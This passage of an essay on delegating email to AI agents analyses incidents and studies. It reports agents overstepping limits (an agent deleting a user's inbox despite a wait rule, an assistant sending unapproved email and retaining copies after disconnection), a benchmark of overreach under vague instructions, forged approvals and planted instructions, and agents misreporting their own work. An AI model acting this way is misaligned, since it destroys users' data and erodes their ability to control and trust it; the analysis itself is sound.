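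Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tested the agent on a small "toy" email list before giving it access to her whole inbox (Fortune, 2026). According to SmarterArticles, the most likely cause is that the real inbox was too big for the model's working memory, and the software lost the rule about waiting when it compressed the material.

When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had violated the rule. That answer is poor evidence about the cause, because she had just stated the rule in her question. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives much the same account, but it also relies on what Yue wrote, so it isn't independent confirmation.

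In Yue's case, the agent sent no messages and nobody else could see its deletions, yet she compared stopping it to defusing a bomb. People can evidently react strongly to an action that others can't see, at least when they have forbidden it and may lose something. This doesn't contradict the students' case, because they had forbidden nothing, but it is a reason not to treat visibility as essential.

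The second incident comes closest to delegation regret. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, was trying out Instinct, an invitation-only assistant made by Spear Street Technology. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* records her August 2026 report that the assistant sent an innocuous email from her account without checking with her. In response, she took back control of her email by disconnecting it from Instinct.

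Stanton did not object to what the email said. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her explanation: "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero." Mittal and colleagues found that frequent users most often respond to a failure by giving the agent new instructions. Stanton went much further, even though the email had apparently done no damage.

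Stanton's case is better evidence than the student ratings in one respect, because she had a real mailbox and changed what the agent could do with it. But it is still one person's public account. Spear Street Technology said it was taking early users' security concerns seriously and had changed the product to prevent some actions, but the statement did not confirm her account.

The third incident may not have happened. In September 2026, a post on X spread screenshots from a Reddit discussion that appeared to show ChatGPT saying it had searched a user's connected Gmail account and emailed the FBI. The post had more than 8.2 million views when IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reported that there was no independent evidence the email had been sent.

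Even if the screenshots are genuine, they show only what the chatbot told its user, and Mittal and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport their own work. Another reason for doubt is that Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action its permission settings covered, though they tested it some months earlier. A copy of the email from the sent folder, with its technical headers, would be much stronger evidence. Without one, the story shouldn't count as a case of an agent exceeding its authority.

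### How often agents exceed their authority

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how often AI agents exceed their authority. They collected 44 documented cases of overreach and built 286 tasks from them, all set in a simulated environment.

For each task, Zhang and colleagues wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but posts a reply from the user's account that contains sensitive code. They score that run as both finished and out of bounds, because the user had given the agent permission to read the forum but not to post there.

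The study's 6,864 runs covered every task with four AI models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best of the 24 combinations of model, effort level and harness to 26.6% for the worst.

Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which an agent had already overstepped, and each task included some pressure to do so again, such as a vague instruction or a forged approval. Most requests to confirm a dentist's appointment include no such pressure. However, the scoring undercounts overreach because it includes only actions the researchers had listed in advance.

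The real rate for everyday email could be far lower than 19.2% and still matter, since Stanton disconnected her email after one unauthorised message. An agent that sends 20 messages a day and oversteps in one out of every 500 would send an unauthorised message about every 25 days.

Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative than the headline figure, because the choice of difficult situations affects both sides of each comparison. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). An agent that resists attackers well may still go too far when its own user is vague. Overall, agents overstepped almost as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%).

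Agents also exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the runs in which they finished the job. A user who judges an agent only by whether it finished the job will miss these cases, so they won't lead her to take back the authority she gave it.

The rate of overreach was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it didn't. This doesn't establish that asking prevents overreach, since agents may ask more often when the limits are easy to see. The user was also another AI model, instructed to refuse anything out of bounds. A busy person might have said yes, so the result doesn't show how well approval prompts work on real people.

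The benchmark also doesn't measure how much users mind. Zhang and colleagues hold that exceeding an instruction damages the relationship whether or not any harm follows. Stanton's reaction fits that view, but the students' reaction to the unannounced schedule file fits it less well, since many of them noticed the file and few wanted a prompt to prevent it. Posting on a forum under the user's name is probably more like the email than the file, but the benchmark's overall rate combines overreach that would infuriate people with overreach they would barely notice.

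### Whether taking back works

An agent may not stop when a user tries to take a task back. Yue typed her stop command from her phone, but the deletions continued until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. Her stop command, like her original rule, was text that the model had to read and act on, so it could fail for the same reasons as any other instruction. A typed command may also have to wait until the agent finishes its current step.

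Ending the program is more reliable than telling the model to stop, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Yue could do that because OpenClaw ran on her own machine. Someone whose agent runs on a company's servers has to use whatever stop control the company provides.

Limits on access also work when the model doesn't follow instructions. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her mail but not to change it, the email service would have refused the deletions, regardless of what the model had lost from its memory. Similarly, a connection without permission to send prevents the agent from sending messages through the account, even if it loses or ignores the instruction "Never send without asking me."

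An account connection can outlast the user's interest in the agent. When someone connects a mailbox, the email provider normally issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's maker presents in place of a password. This token typically expires within hours, but a second, longer-lived one lets the maker obtain replacements without asking the user again. This allows the agent to answer mail overnight, but it also means that a user who deletes the app from her phone may leave a working connection behind for months.

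A user who stops using an agent may leave all of its access to her email account in place. The surest way to end that access is to remove the agent from the list of connected apps in the email account itself, because the email provider then stops issuing new tokens. Depending on the service, a token already in use may keep working until it expires.

An AI agent that loses access to an email account still has the emails it has already copied. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected the agent Instinct from her Google account in August 2026. Three hours later it sent her a summary of her inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675*, Instinct had kept copies of her emails so that it could search them later, and the last stored email dated from before she disconnected it. The reports do not confirm that it could still get into her Gmail account.

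The disconnection apparently stopped new mail from reaching the agent, but Vo could reasonably have expected it to do more. A disconnected agent that has stored old emails can't send anything from the account, but it can still summarise what her contacts wrote to her or use their words in a draft. If Instinct stored Stanton's mail in the same way, disconnecting her account would have prevented another unapproved email but would not have removed the emails the assistant already had.

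Deleting the copies is a separate step. The AI Downside reports that another tester, Peter Yang, could not get Instinct's assistant to delete his Gmail records until the company added a tool for it, after public complaints. The same article reports that Instinct's terms claimed a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store and use what its users provided, including to train AI models. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised five days after Vo's experience, allows the company to use the information it collects to "provide, develop, and improve" its services.

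## Authenticity: when a message is expected to be the sender's own work

A user may still think an email should have come from her, even if her agent wrote it well and had full permission to send it. In February 2023, Vanderbilt University sent its students a letter, written by ChatGPT, about the shooting at Michigan State University. Many people were upset to learn that ChatGPT had written it, and the administration apologised. The letter urged people to reflect on the shooting and help create a safe and inclusive environment, which hardly anyone would object to, and the Prindle Institute (2023) asks what exactly was wrong with it.

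What readers missed was presumably authenticity, the degree to which a message is the sender's own thought and effort, and to which recipients take it to be so. A common explanation of why authenticity matters runs as follows:

1. Some messages matter to the recipient mainly as evidence that the sender cares.
2. People judge how much someone cares partly by the effort they make.
3. Delegating a message to AI removes much of that effort.
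4. So a delegated message of this kind is worth less to the recipient, even if its words are better.

If the argument is right, some users will take back certain messages no matter how well the agent writes.

### Messages that show the sender cares

The largest body of evidence comes from the University of Kent. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who had used AI for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to a marriage proposal. Participants were harshest about love letters, apologies and wedding vows, according to the university's own account of the research (Collins, *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*). They saw people who used AI for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and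 lazier, even when the writing was good and the person was honest about using AI. They were far less critical of someone who used it for a dinner recipe.

This supports the first premise well, because AI saves effort on a recipe too. Claessens and colleagues found that people thought worse of someone's character for saving effort mainly when the task was part of a relationship.

The participants were reacting to scenarios, with none of their own relationships at stake. The nearest thing to a real case in Collins's account is a Reddit post by a newlywed who was deeply hurt to learn that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows.

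An older and smaller survey suggests that people disagree widely about using AI help for ordinary friendly acts. Wei, Kang and Liu (2023), in *What if I Use Help for This?*, asked 114 US adults about 25 things friends do for each other. Each person rated three of them, saying how important it was that the friend made a sincere effort and how much they would mind if the friend had used AI or asked strangers in an online community. The more important sincerity was, the more people minded AI help, but the correlation was only 0.22, so sincerity accounted for about 5% of the variation in how much they minded. The average objection to AI help was 4.02 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral.

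Advice on financial goals shows why the first premise needs the word "mainly". People thought sincere effort was important when a friend gave them this advice (5.71 out of 7), yet they hardly objected to AI help with it (3.00). Sound financial advice is useful no matter who worked it out. Only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, so the exact figures could easily be off.

Messages at work can also seem less sincere when AI did much of the writing. Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida surveyed about 1,100 professionals for *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025). The respondents read a congratulatory message and learned that a supervisor had written it with a low, medium or high level of AI help. When the level was low, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when it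 was high.

A congratulatory email is probably close to the worst kind for a manager to delegate to AI. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes related research in which people reacted badly to AI-written sympathy from a boss, but minded much less when the message announced a routine personnel change. A manager could reasonably let an agent announce routine personnel changes but write messages of sympathy herself.

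### Effort as a sign of care

According to signalling theory, which comes from economics, effort should count because a signal is more believable if the sender has to give something up to send it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, give the example of a handwritten apology, which takes longer than a text message and is harder to fake. With a chatbot, people can produce a long, considerate apology with almost no effort, so the apology does much less to distinguish those who are sorry from those who aren't.

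Bingjie Liu and colleagues ran an early test at Ohio State University of how people react when a friend uses AI to help write a personal message (*Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, 2023). They asked 208 adults to imagine a good friend called Taylor, who replied to a message about burnout, a conflict with a colleague, or an approaching birthday. Taylor had drafted the reply and then revised it alone, with an AI system, or with a member of an online writing community. Participants who thought AI had helped believed Taylor had made less effort. They were also less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it.

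Help from another person did about as much damage as help from AI. In a 2023 Ohio State University study by Liu, published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*, the two kinds of help did not differ significantly in perceived effort, participants' satisfaction or uncertainty, or how appropriate the help seemed. This fits the effort argument, because the sender saved effort either way, and is harder to explain if people simply dislike machines. With around 70 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. In a survey by Wei and colleagues, people who objected to AI help with an activity usually objected to human help as well (a correlation of 0.81).

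In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation that has less to do with effort. They suggest that AI help makes a message, kind or unkind, weaker evidence about its sender.

In Khadpe and colleagues' first study, 119 people read a message from a friend called John, who either apologised for a failed event or blamed the reader for it. Half the messages were labelled as partly written with AI help. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write this way, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 9 and 3, for example, give 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. A score of 0.5 means that the participant thought a warm person and a cold person were equally likely to write this way.

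The apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it, so readers could not tell from the labelled apology whether John was warm. The score for the message of blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but this change was not statistically significant.

The second study added messages of thanks and bragging, and its 280 participants directly rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

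| Message | Warmth without the AI label | Warmth with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered ratings only for the two kind messages. If people took AI use as a sign of a cold person, it should have lowered all four ratings. Ratings for bragging and blame rose slightly, but with about 35 people in each group, those rises could be chance. We can therefore be more confident that the label makes the sender of a kind message seem less warm than that it makes the sender of an unkind one seem warmer. Even with the label, John's warmth rating for the apology was above the midpoint of the scale.

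Khadpe and colleagues also asked why John had used AI. Of the 145 explanations in the answers, half (73) were that he needed help finding the right words. Only 11 mentioned laziness, and 9 mentioned a lack of regard for the reader. So most people who saw the label did not accuse John of avoiding effort.

A sender's best response depends on whether recipients want effort or evidence of the sender's thoughts and feelings. If they want effort, an hour spent perfecting the prompts should earn some credit. If they want evidence, that hour doesn't help, and the sender would do better to include details that only someone who had been paying attention could know. Both probably matter. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports a second experiment by Zhu and Molnar in which two beliefs accounted for the lower ratings of AI users: that they had made less mental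 effort, and that their messages reflected their feelings less accurately.

Hartford and Stein (2024), in *The Machine Speaks*, go further than the second premise and argue that effort in a relationship can have value in itself. On their view, a husband who has no doubts about his wife's love could still lose something if an agent wrote her anniversary letter to him, because she didn't spend the evening on it. The experiments can't test this, since they measure what people infer about a sender. But the argument explains why a sender might want to write a message herself even if the recipient needs no convincing.

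### How much effort an agent removes

Delegating a message can remove a little of the sender's effort or nearly all of it. Suppose a user remembers that a friend's father died a year ago, decides to write, and tells her agent to mention the fishing trip the three of them took. The agent chooses the words, but she remembered the date and decided to write, which is arguably better evidence of care than a well-written sentence. If she had instead given the agent standing permission to send condolences on anniversaries, her friend could have received the same email even if she hadn't thought about the friend at all.

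Readers take some account of how much the AI did. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, showed 261 people in Japan a set of texts and asked them to rate their impressions of the writer. They then told the readers that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the writer again. GPT-4o had in fact written all the texts, so the percentages were fictional and unrelated to the quality of the writing. The analysis covers 990 pairs of ratings.

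The higher the percentage, the more the writer's ratings fell on all five measures. The effect also depended on the type of text. One group consisted of personal messages: an email to a friend after a long silence, a thank-you letter, and a letter to a friend in hospital. For these, disclosure lowered ratings of the writer's caring by roughly half a point more, on a seven-point scale, than for factual texts such as an encyclopedia entry. Ratings of the writer's competence fell less for the personal messages than for the factual texts.

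Participants were more tolerant in their comments than these results might suggest. The most common of nine themes, in 183 of 929 comments, was that the writer had used AI appropriately, as an assistant. About two thirds of those comments were about texts with a disclosed share below 50%. Complaints about missing effort (103 comments) came mostly from people who had learned that the share was 50% or more.

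For personal messages, some readers objected to much smaller contributions from AI. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology because AI had supplied 10% of it. Another, after learning that AI had produced 30% of a letter of encouragement, wrote that they had only wanted "some words of encouragement in their own voice". The third premise therefore needs qualifying, because a sender who delegates a personal message can still do much of the work but may get little credit for it.

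Asking the same people for ratings before and after the disclosure probably made the fall look larger, since participants could easily see what the researchers had changed. Participants who knew more about AI were more forgiving.

### When the AI's words are better

According to this argument, a delegated message can be better worded and still be worth less. Several experiments have separated the effect of a message's wording from the effect of what people believed about its source.

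Researchers at USC's Marshall School of Business gave people supportive replies written by either an AI or another person, and separately varied whether the replies were labeled as AI or human. The AI was better than untrained people at providing emotional support, but participants valued a reply less when they believed it came from an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 participants held online text conversations designed to make strangers feel close. In the more emotional conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants thought they were talking to a person.

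*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that participants preferred to hear from a human even though they gave the AI's responses better ratings. They also rated the AI's responses as taking more effort than the human ones, and responses that seemed to take more effort scored much higher for empathy. People evidently judge effort partly from the text, perhaps because a long and specific reply looks like hard work. This result doesn't undermine the second premise, but it seems to weaken the third, because a delegated message might appear to have taken more effort than the sender's own.

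In these three studies, however, participants talked with an AI or a stranger. None received a message that a friend had used an AI to write. When a person feels supported by a chatbot, they have no reason to wonder why the sender delegated the writing.

Popular Science's *Sounding like an AI chatbot may hurt your credibility* describes an experiment in which 219 pairs of people discussed policy issues. Researchers gave Google-style smart replies to both partners, one or neither. The suggestions made up about one in seven messages. They made the language more positive and led people to rate their partners more favourably. But people who suspected that their partner was using smart replies often judged that partner more negatively.

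People thought better of partners who used the AI, but worse of partners they suspected of using it. It is less certain that suspicion caused the lower opinion, because a person who already finds someone cold may be quicker to suspect them of using AI. The pairs were also discussing policy, so an AI-suggested "Sounds good!" did little harm.

### Recipients who do not suspect anything

A recipient can hold AI use against the sender only if she knows or suspects it, and in daily life she usually has only the message to go on. Zhu and Molnar, at the University of Michigan, tested this situation in November 2024 by asking 647 US adults to imagine an email from someone called Alex: a thank-you message from a close friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter, or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all four. The researchers told one group nothing about how Alex had produced the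 email. They told the other three groups that Alex had written every word, that a chatbot had generated the whole text, or that it could be either.

Everyone then rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity, intelligence and thoughtfulness. Zhu and Molnar put the ratings on a common scale, where 0 is the average and higher is better. Alex scored 0.39 when readers knew Alex had written the message and −0.94 when they knew Alex had used AI, which is a very large gap. Readers who were given no information gave Alex 0.43, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.39, so they apparently didn't consider that AI might have been involved.

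Alex scored 0.13 when the email could have been either. Zhu and Molnar used this to estimate how suspicious people were. They assumed that an uncertain reader averages the two known cases, weighted by how likely each seems:

impression when uncertain = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

Here p is the probability the reader assigns to AI having written the email. Setting the left side to 0.13 gives p ≈ 0.19. Even after being prompted to think about AI, readers behaved as if the email was about four times as likely to be Alex's own work as to be AI's.

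Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the participants' lack of suspicion. PsyPost reports that heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. In the previous two weeks, 46% of the participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone, but on average they guessed that only 34% of the people close to them had ever done so. The University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* reports more than 1,300 participants across two experiments.

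The emails came from an imaginary person, Alex, so readers could not compare them with Alex's usual writing, as a friend might to detect AI use. Molnar accepts in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that people may be more suspicious in some real settings, such as universities. People have also had two years since the first experiment to get used to AI-written messages.

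Still, the finding limits how well the effort argument explains why people take tasks back. Recipients may strongly dislike delegated messages, but they won't complain about messages they don't recognise as delegated. The sender may even get warmer replies than before. Until someone finds out, any pressure to take the task back has to come from the sender herself.

### The sender's guilt

In five experiments with hundreds of participants, Givi and colleagues asked people to imagine using AI to write heartfelt messages, such as appreciation emails, birthday cards and love letters. In every scenario, people expected to feel guiltier than if they had written the message themselves.

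People felt no guilt about a greeting card with a printed message, even though buying one takes very little effort. They felt as guilty about a message that a friend had secretly written for them as about one written by AI. Givi and colleagues conclude that the guilt comes from taking credit for someone else's words. A card buyer doesn't take that credit, because everyone knows the buyer didn't write the verse. Hass (2026), whose dissertation *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* includes this research, likewise attributes the guilt to people seeing the act as dishonest.

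The recipient may therefore object that the sender made little effort or that the message reveals little about her, while the sender may object to pretending that she wrote it herself. She could admit that AI wrote it, but in Zhu and Molnar's experiment Alex scored worst when readers knew that AI had written the message.

Guilt was weaker when the recipient was an acquaintance or when the sender never delivered the message. It also depends on the content, and few people would feel guilty about an AI-written shopping list. Hass told TechRadar, in *I write about AI for a living*, that the strongest reactions concern things like birthday wishes, wedding vows and notes of appreciation.

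These people were predicting how they would feel, and they could be wrong. They also imagined requesting a text and signing it, which differs from having an agent send one unprompted. A user whose agent sent her aunt a birthday message overnight might feel less guilty because she did nothing, or more guilty because she forgot the birthday and was thanked anyway.

### Disclosure and the double standard

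People seem to judge their own use of AI more leniently than other people's. Cardon and Coman asked respondents about their own AI-assisted writing and their supervisors'. Respondents rated their own use much the same whether the AI had helped a little or a lot, but the amount of help made a clear difference to how they rated supervisors. A manager with the same double standard could send AI-written praise in good conscience to staff who would think less of her for it.

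A similar gap appears when people consider whether a writer should disclose AI use at all. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 US adults one scenario, which put them in the position of either the reader or the writer. The scenarios varied in four other ways:

- whether the writer could have produced something comparable without AI
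- how much effort the writer had put in
- whether the writer had steered the AI towards something specific or let it take the lead
- how much of the AI's text had gone into the final version unchanged

The participants then answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The odds of answering yes were 79.7% lower for writers than for readers.

That figure describes cases where the writer had let the AI take the lead. In the statistical model, taking the writer's position lowers the log odds of a yes by 1.593, but a separate term adds back 1.547 when the writer had steered the AI closely. In that case, with the other factors at their low settings, the gap between readers and writers almost disappears. Readers and writers disagreed most about text for which the AI had done the thinking, and an agent that acts on a standing permission produces a lot of such text.

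Fang and colleagues were surprised to find that effort made no detectable difference to whether people thought disclosure was necessary. This counts only somewhat against the effort argument, because the scenarios covered things like cover letters, tutorials and blog posts, where the reader isn't looking for affection. People may also think a writer who made no effort is uncaring without thinking she has to disclose it.

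Each participant saw only one side, so the experiment shows that the position matters, but not that the same person demands disclosure from others and avoids it herself. There is other evidence that writers don't disclose their use of AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors.

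### Whether approving a draft is enough

A user who reads and approves her agent's condolence note has done more than one whose agent sends it without her review. She has checked that the note is true and that she agrees with it. She has also thought of her friend, at least while reading, so a line like "I've been thinking of you" is not entirely false. Approving the note gives her some responsibility for the words, but it doesn't mean that she came up with them or that writing was her idea.

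Approving an email drafted by AI is similar to choosing a greeting card, where the buyer picks a suitable verse from several written by strangers. Nobody feels deceived by the card, but its recipient can see that the sender chose the verse, whereas an approved email looks exactly like one the sender wrote.

Being open about using AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to the University of Guelph, Claessens and colleagues tested what they considered the best case, in which someone used AI for ideas and feedback, didn't copy its text, and was completely open about it. For love letters, vows and apologies, participants still rated this person as less moral, less warm and less authentic than someone who hadn't used AI. There was no such penalty for computer code and recipes. The person in the best case did much more of the work than someone who approves a finished draft. Participants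 in the Ohio State experiment also objected, even though Taylor wrote the first draft and the AI only helped to revise it.

Editing can still reduce readers' objections. Zhu and Molnar cite an earlier experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which readers were less bothered by AI help with an apology if it was limited to translation or correcting grammar. In Fang and colleagues' model, putting the AI's text into the final version with few changes multiplied a reader's odds of wanting disclosure by about 2.6, while steering the AI towards something specific cut those odds by about 70%. A user who approves a draft unchanged is still using the AI's text with few changes, and has steered the AI only if they told the agent what to say.

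Givi and colleagues advise people to use AI for suggestions and then add details that only they would know. They don't report testing this advice, but it fits Khadpe's explanation well. Mentioning the fishing trip shows the friend something about the sender that an elegant sentence about grief doesn't. An agent following this advice would ask the user what she wants to say before writing a personal message. An approval prompt comes too late, because the agent has already finished a draft and approving it is the easiest thing to do.

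### Whether guilt makes people stop

None of these experiments tracked whether senders who felt guilty then took the task back, though guilt seems an obvious reason to do so. Givi and colleagues measured the guilt people expected to feel, and the Kent, Ohio State and Michigan researchers measured what people thought of someone else.

The closest evidence on use is a conference poster about schoolwork. Dodson and Henniger (2026), in *Guilt In the Use of Generative AI By University Students*, surveyed students in Tennessee and found that those who used AI more for schoolwork felt less guilty about it. Guilt may have kept some students from using AI, heavy users may have got used to it, or students who saw nothing wrong with AI may have used it more from the start. A correlation can't distinguish these explanations. Also, a student who gets AI to write an essay is worried about cheating, which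 is different from misleading a friend.

Blame from a recipient might be more effective, since it is harder to ignore. After a partner has found out that AI was used for the wedding vows, most people would presumably write the anniversary card themselves. They would be fully taking back the task, for a reason unrelated to how well the AI writes. But this depends on the recipient finding out, which Zhu and Molnar's results suggest is uncommon.

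A provider of email agents could look for the effect of guilt in its own records. If guilt leads people to take tasks back, users who let an agent write to everyone should stop using it for partners, relatives and close friends after it has sent them something personal, even if the recipient replied warmly, but keep using it for acquaintances and businesses. The records would still miss people who feel guilty but continue to delegate. There may be many of them, because keeping quiet about the agent takes less effort than writing the message themselves.

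## Voice: whether a message sounds like its sender

Users can notice that a draft doesn't sound like them before anyone else sees it. Voice means the habits of wording, tone and content by which people who know a sender recognise them. For example, a sister might open every message with "right, so", or a manager might never write an email longer than two lines.

A message can have voice without authenticity. Suppose an AI agent sends a birthday message to a user's oldest friend, with the right nickname and her usual joke about his knees, and she never reads it. The friend would recognise her voice, but she put no thought or effort into the message. An authentic message can also lack the sender's voice. A man who normally texts in fragments might spend an evening with a chatbot working out how to thank his brother for a loan. He means every word of the four balanced paragraphs he sends, but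 they sound so unlike him that his brother wonders who wrote them.

A user can fix only the second message by rewriting it in her own words, because the problem with the first isn't its wording.

### How an agent imitates a person

The simplest method is to put examples in the prompt. The user supplies a few old emails, the software adds them to the request, and the model writes something similar without being retrained.

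With retrieval, the software stores the user's past messages, finds the ones closest in meaning to the current conversation and adds them to the prompt. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system like this to imitate the paper's lead author. They started from 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about ten years. For each reply, the software added 50 retrieved extracts to a prompt that also included his personality test results, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography.

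A model can also be trained, which adjusts its internal numbers until its replies resemble the person's. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model to read part of a real conversation and produce the message the person had sent next. The training cost less than $5 in computing.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Across the whole test, training mainly helped with brevity and informal phrasing, and retrieval mainly helped with opinions and preferences. For example, when asked to choose between big cities and smaller ones, the volunteer preferred big cities because you meet all kinds of people there. The model that had only been through training replied, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal! What about you?" This is casual enough for a text message but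 gives no opinion. A version that combined training with stored memories answered that small cities were too slow.

Retrieval may also make models worse at imitating a person's style. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had models imitate 400 everyday writers from five samples each, then used software to guess whose style each result imitated. When they picked the sample emails at random, the imitated writer was among the software's five best guesses 69% of the time. This fell to 36% when all the samples were on the same topic as the new email. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show too little of how a person writes. Retrieval systems also tend to choose past messages on the same topic as the new one.

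Any of these methods would probably have more trouble learning what a person would leave unsaid, because an archive holds the messages someone sent but not the reply she deleted or the question she decided not to ask her mother. Shi and colleagues found that models with access to memories sometimes forced personal details into conversations where they didn't belong. Wellyanto's system had the opposite problem. In one conversation, a friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party, but the system did nothing with the reference.

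### What software recognises

Wang and colleagues also used software that tests whether the same person wrote two texts. It attributed about 96% of the imitation emails to the right author, but only 17% to 21% of the imitation blog posts. The email result is less impressive given that models shown no samples of the person's writing already scored about 85%. Each model worked from a summary of the real email, so the software may have been matching content, or the general form of a work email, more than voice. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

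*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. Each model read three reviews by one person, then reviewed a different kind of product in that person's style. Gupta and Ishihara measured the distance between texts with software trained to place texts by the same author close together. Two real reviews by the same person were about 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people about 0.37. An imitation counted as successful if it was within 0.2648 of the sample reviews.

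Five of the models succeeded in at most 2.5% of attempts, and three of those never succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5%, but it seems to have done so largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched sentences in the samples. The researchers found only 58 exact matches when they compared the same reviewers' real reviews with each other. A longer prompt that strongly warned against copying reduced Gemini's matches to 690.

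An email agent that reuses whole sentences from a user's sent folder will sound like her, but it may send one grieving friend a line she wrote to another.

### Whether friends can tell

Three studies asked people who knew the person being imitated, because software can detect patterns that no reader would notice and fail to detect a joke that any friend would recognize.

Shi and colleagues had participants chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI imitation, then say which it was. Participants mistook the best of the trained models for the real person in 44% of chats, and the best of the prompted models in 25%. When they were chatting with the real person, they mistook them for an AI 29% of the time. Friends and siblings who seldom texted the person also struggled to tell the difference. People apparently learn to recognise someone's written voice by reading their messages,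 and not just by being close to them.

In Guo and colleagues' study, seven of a volunteer's acquaintances ranked the volunteer's real replies alongside several imitations, and most often put the real one first. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the imitations. This is unsurprising, since a stranger, such as a landlord or a new client, has almost no way to check whether a message sounds like its sender. Strangers can only judge whether it sounds human, and people do that poorly too. Scientific American cites a 2024 study in which they were about 57% accurate at telling human text from machine text.

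Wellyanto and colleagues ran the most demanding test. Twenty friends, who had known the author for an average of six and a half years, each exchanged messages with him and his AI imitator in the same chat. They believed that both were people and that one was an impostor. Thirteen correctly picked the author. If they had all been guessing, about ten would have been right, and a split as uneven as 13 to 7 would be common, so the result doesn't settle whether his friends could tell the two apart.

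People were not much better at spotting a human impostor. In a separate part of the study, groups of three friends played the same game without AI, and the guesser chose the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds. Guessers who chose wrong rated their confidence at 72% on average.

The friends' comments are more useful than the score. Several thought the imitator overdid the author's habits. It used too many emoji and wrote "Yo bruh" three times in identically formatted messages. It also said "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, though the author usually saves it for the end. One friend called the imitator incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't argue back. Some of this may have been caused by the prompt, which told the model to stay on topic.

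The test was harder for the AI than everyday messaging because the friends were looking for an impostor. But it was also easier, because the players had to discuss problems such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred personal questions that would have exposed the AI. Outside the test, friends mostly write about people they know and things they have done together. All three studies also used models that are now well out of date, so current ones may do better.

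### When everyone's writing sounds alike

Most people who use AI for email ask a chatbot to tidy up what they have written, rather than build a system that imitates them. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how recognisable writers remain after this kind of editing. They trained software to recognise authors from their own writing, then had an AI model rewrite other texts by the same authors to be clearer and more professional. The table shows how often the software named the right author.

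| Type of writing | Random guessing | Original text | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs (50 authors) | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Workplace email (20 authors) | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles (25 authors) | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The news result held up because each journalist covered a particular subject, and the rewriting kept those subjects. In the blogs and emails, the software had to rely more on style. The rewriting also made the texts more alike, though their meaning stayed close to the original.

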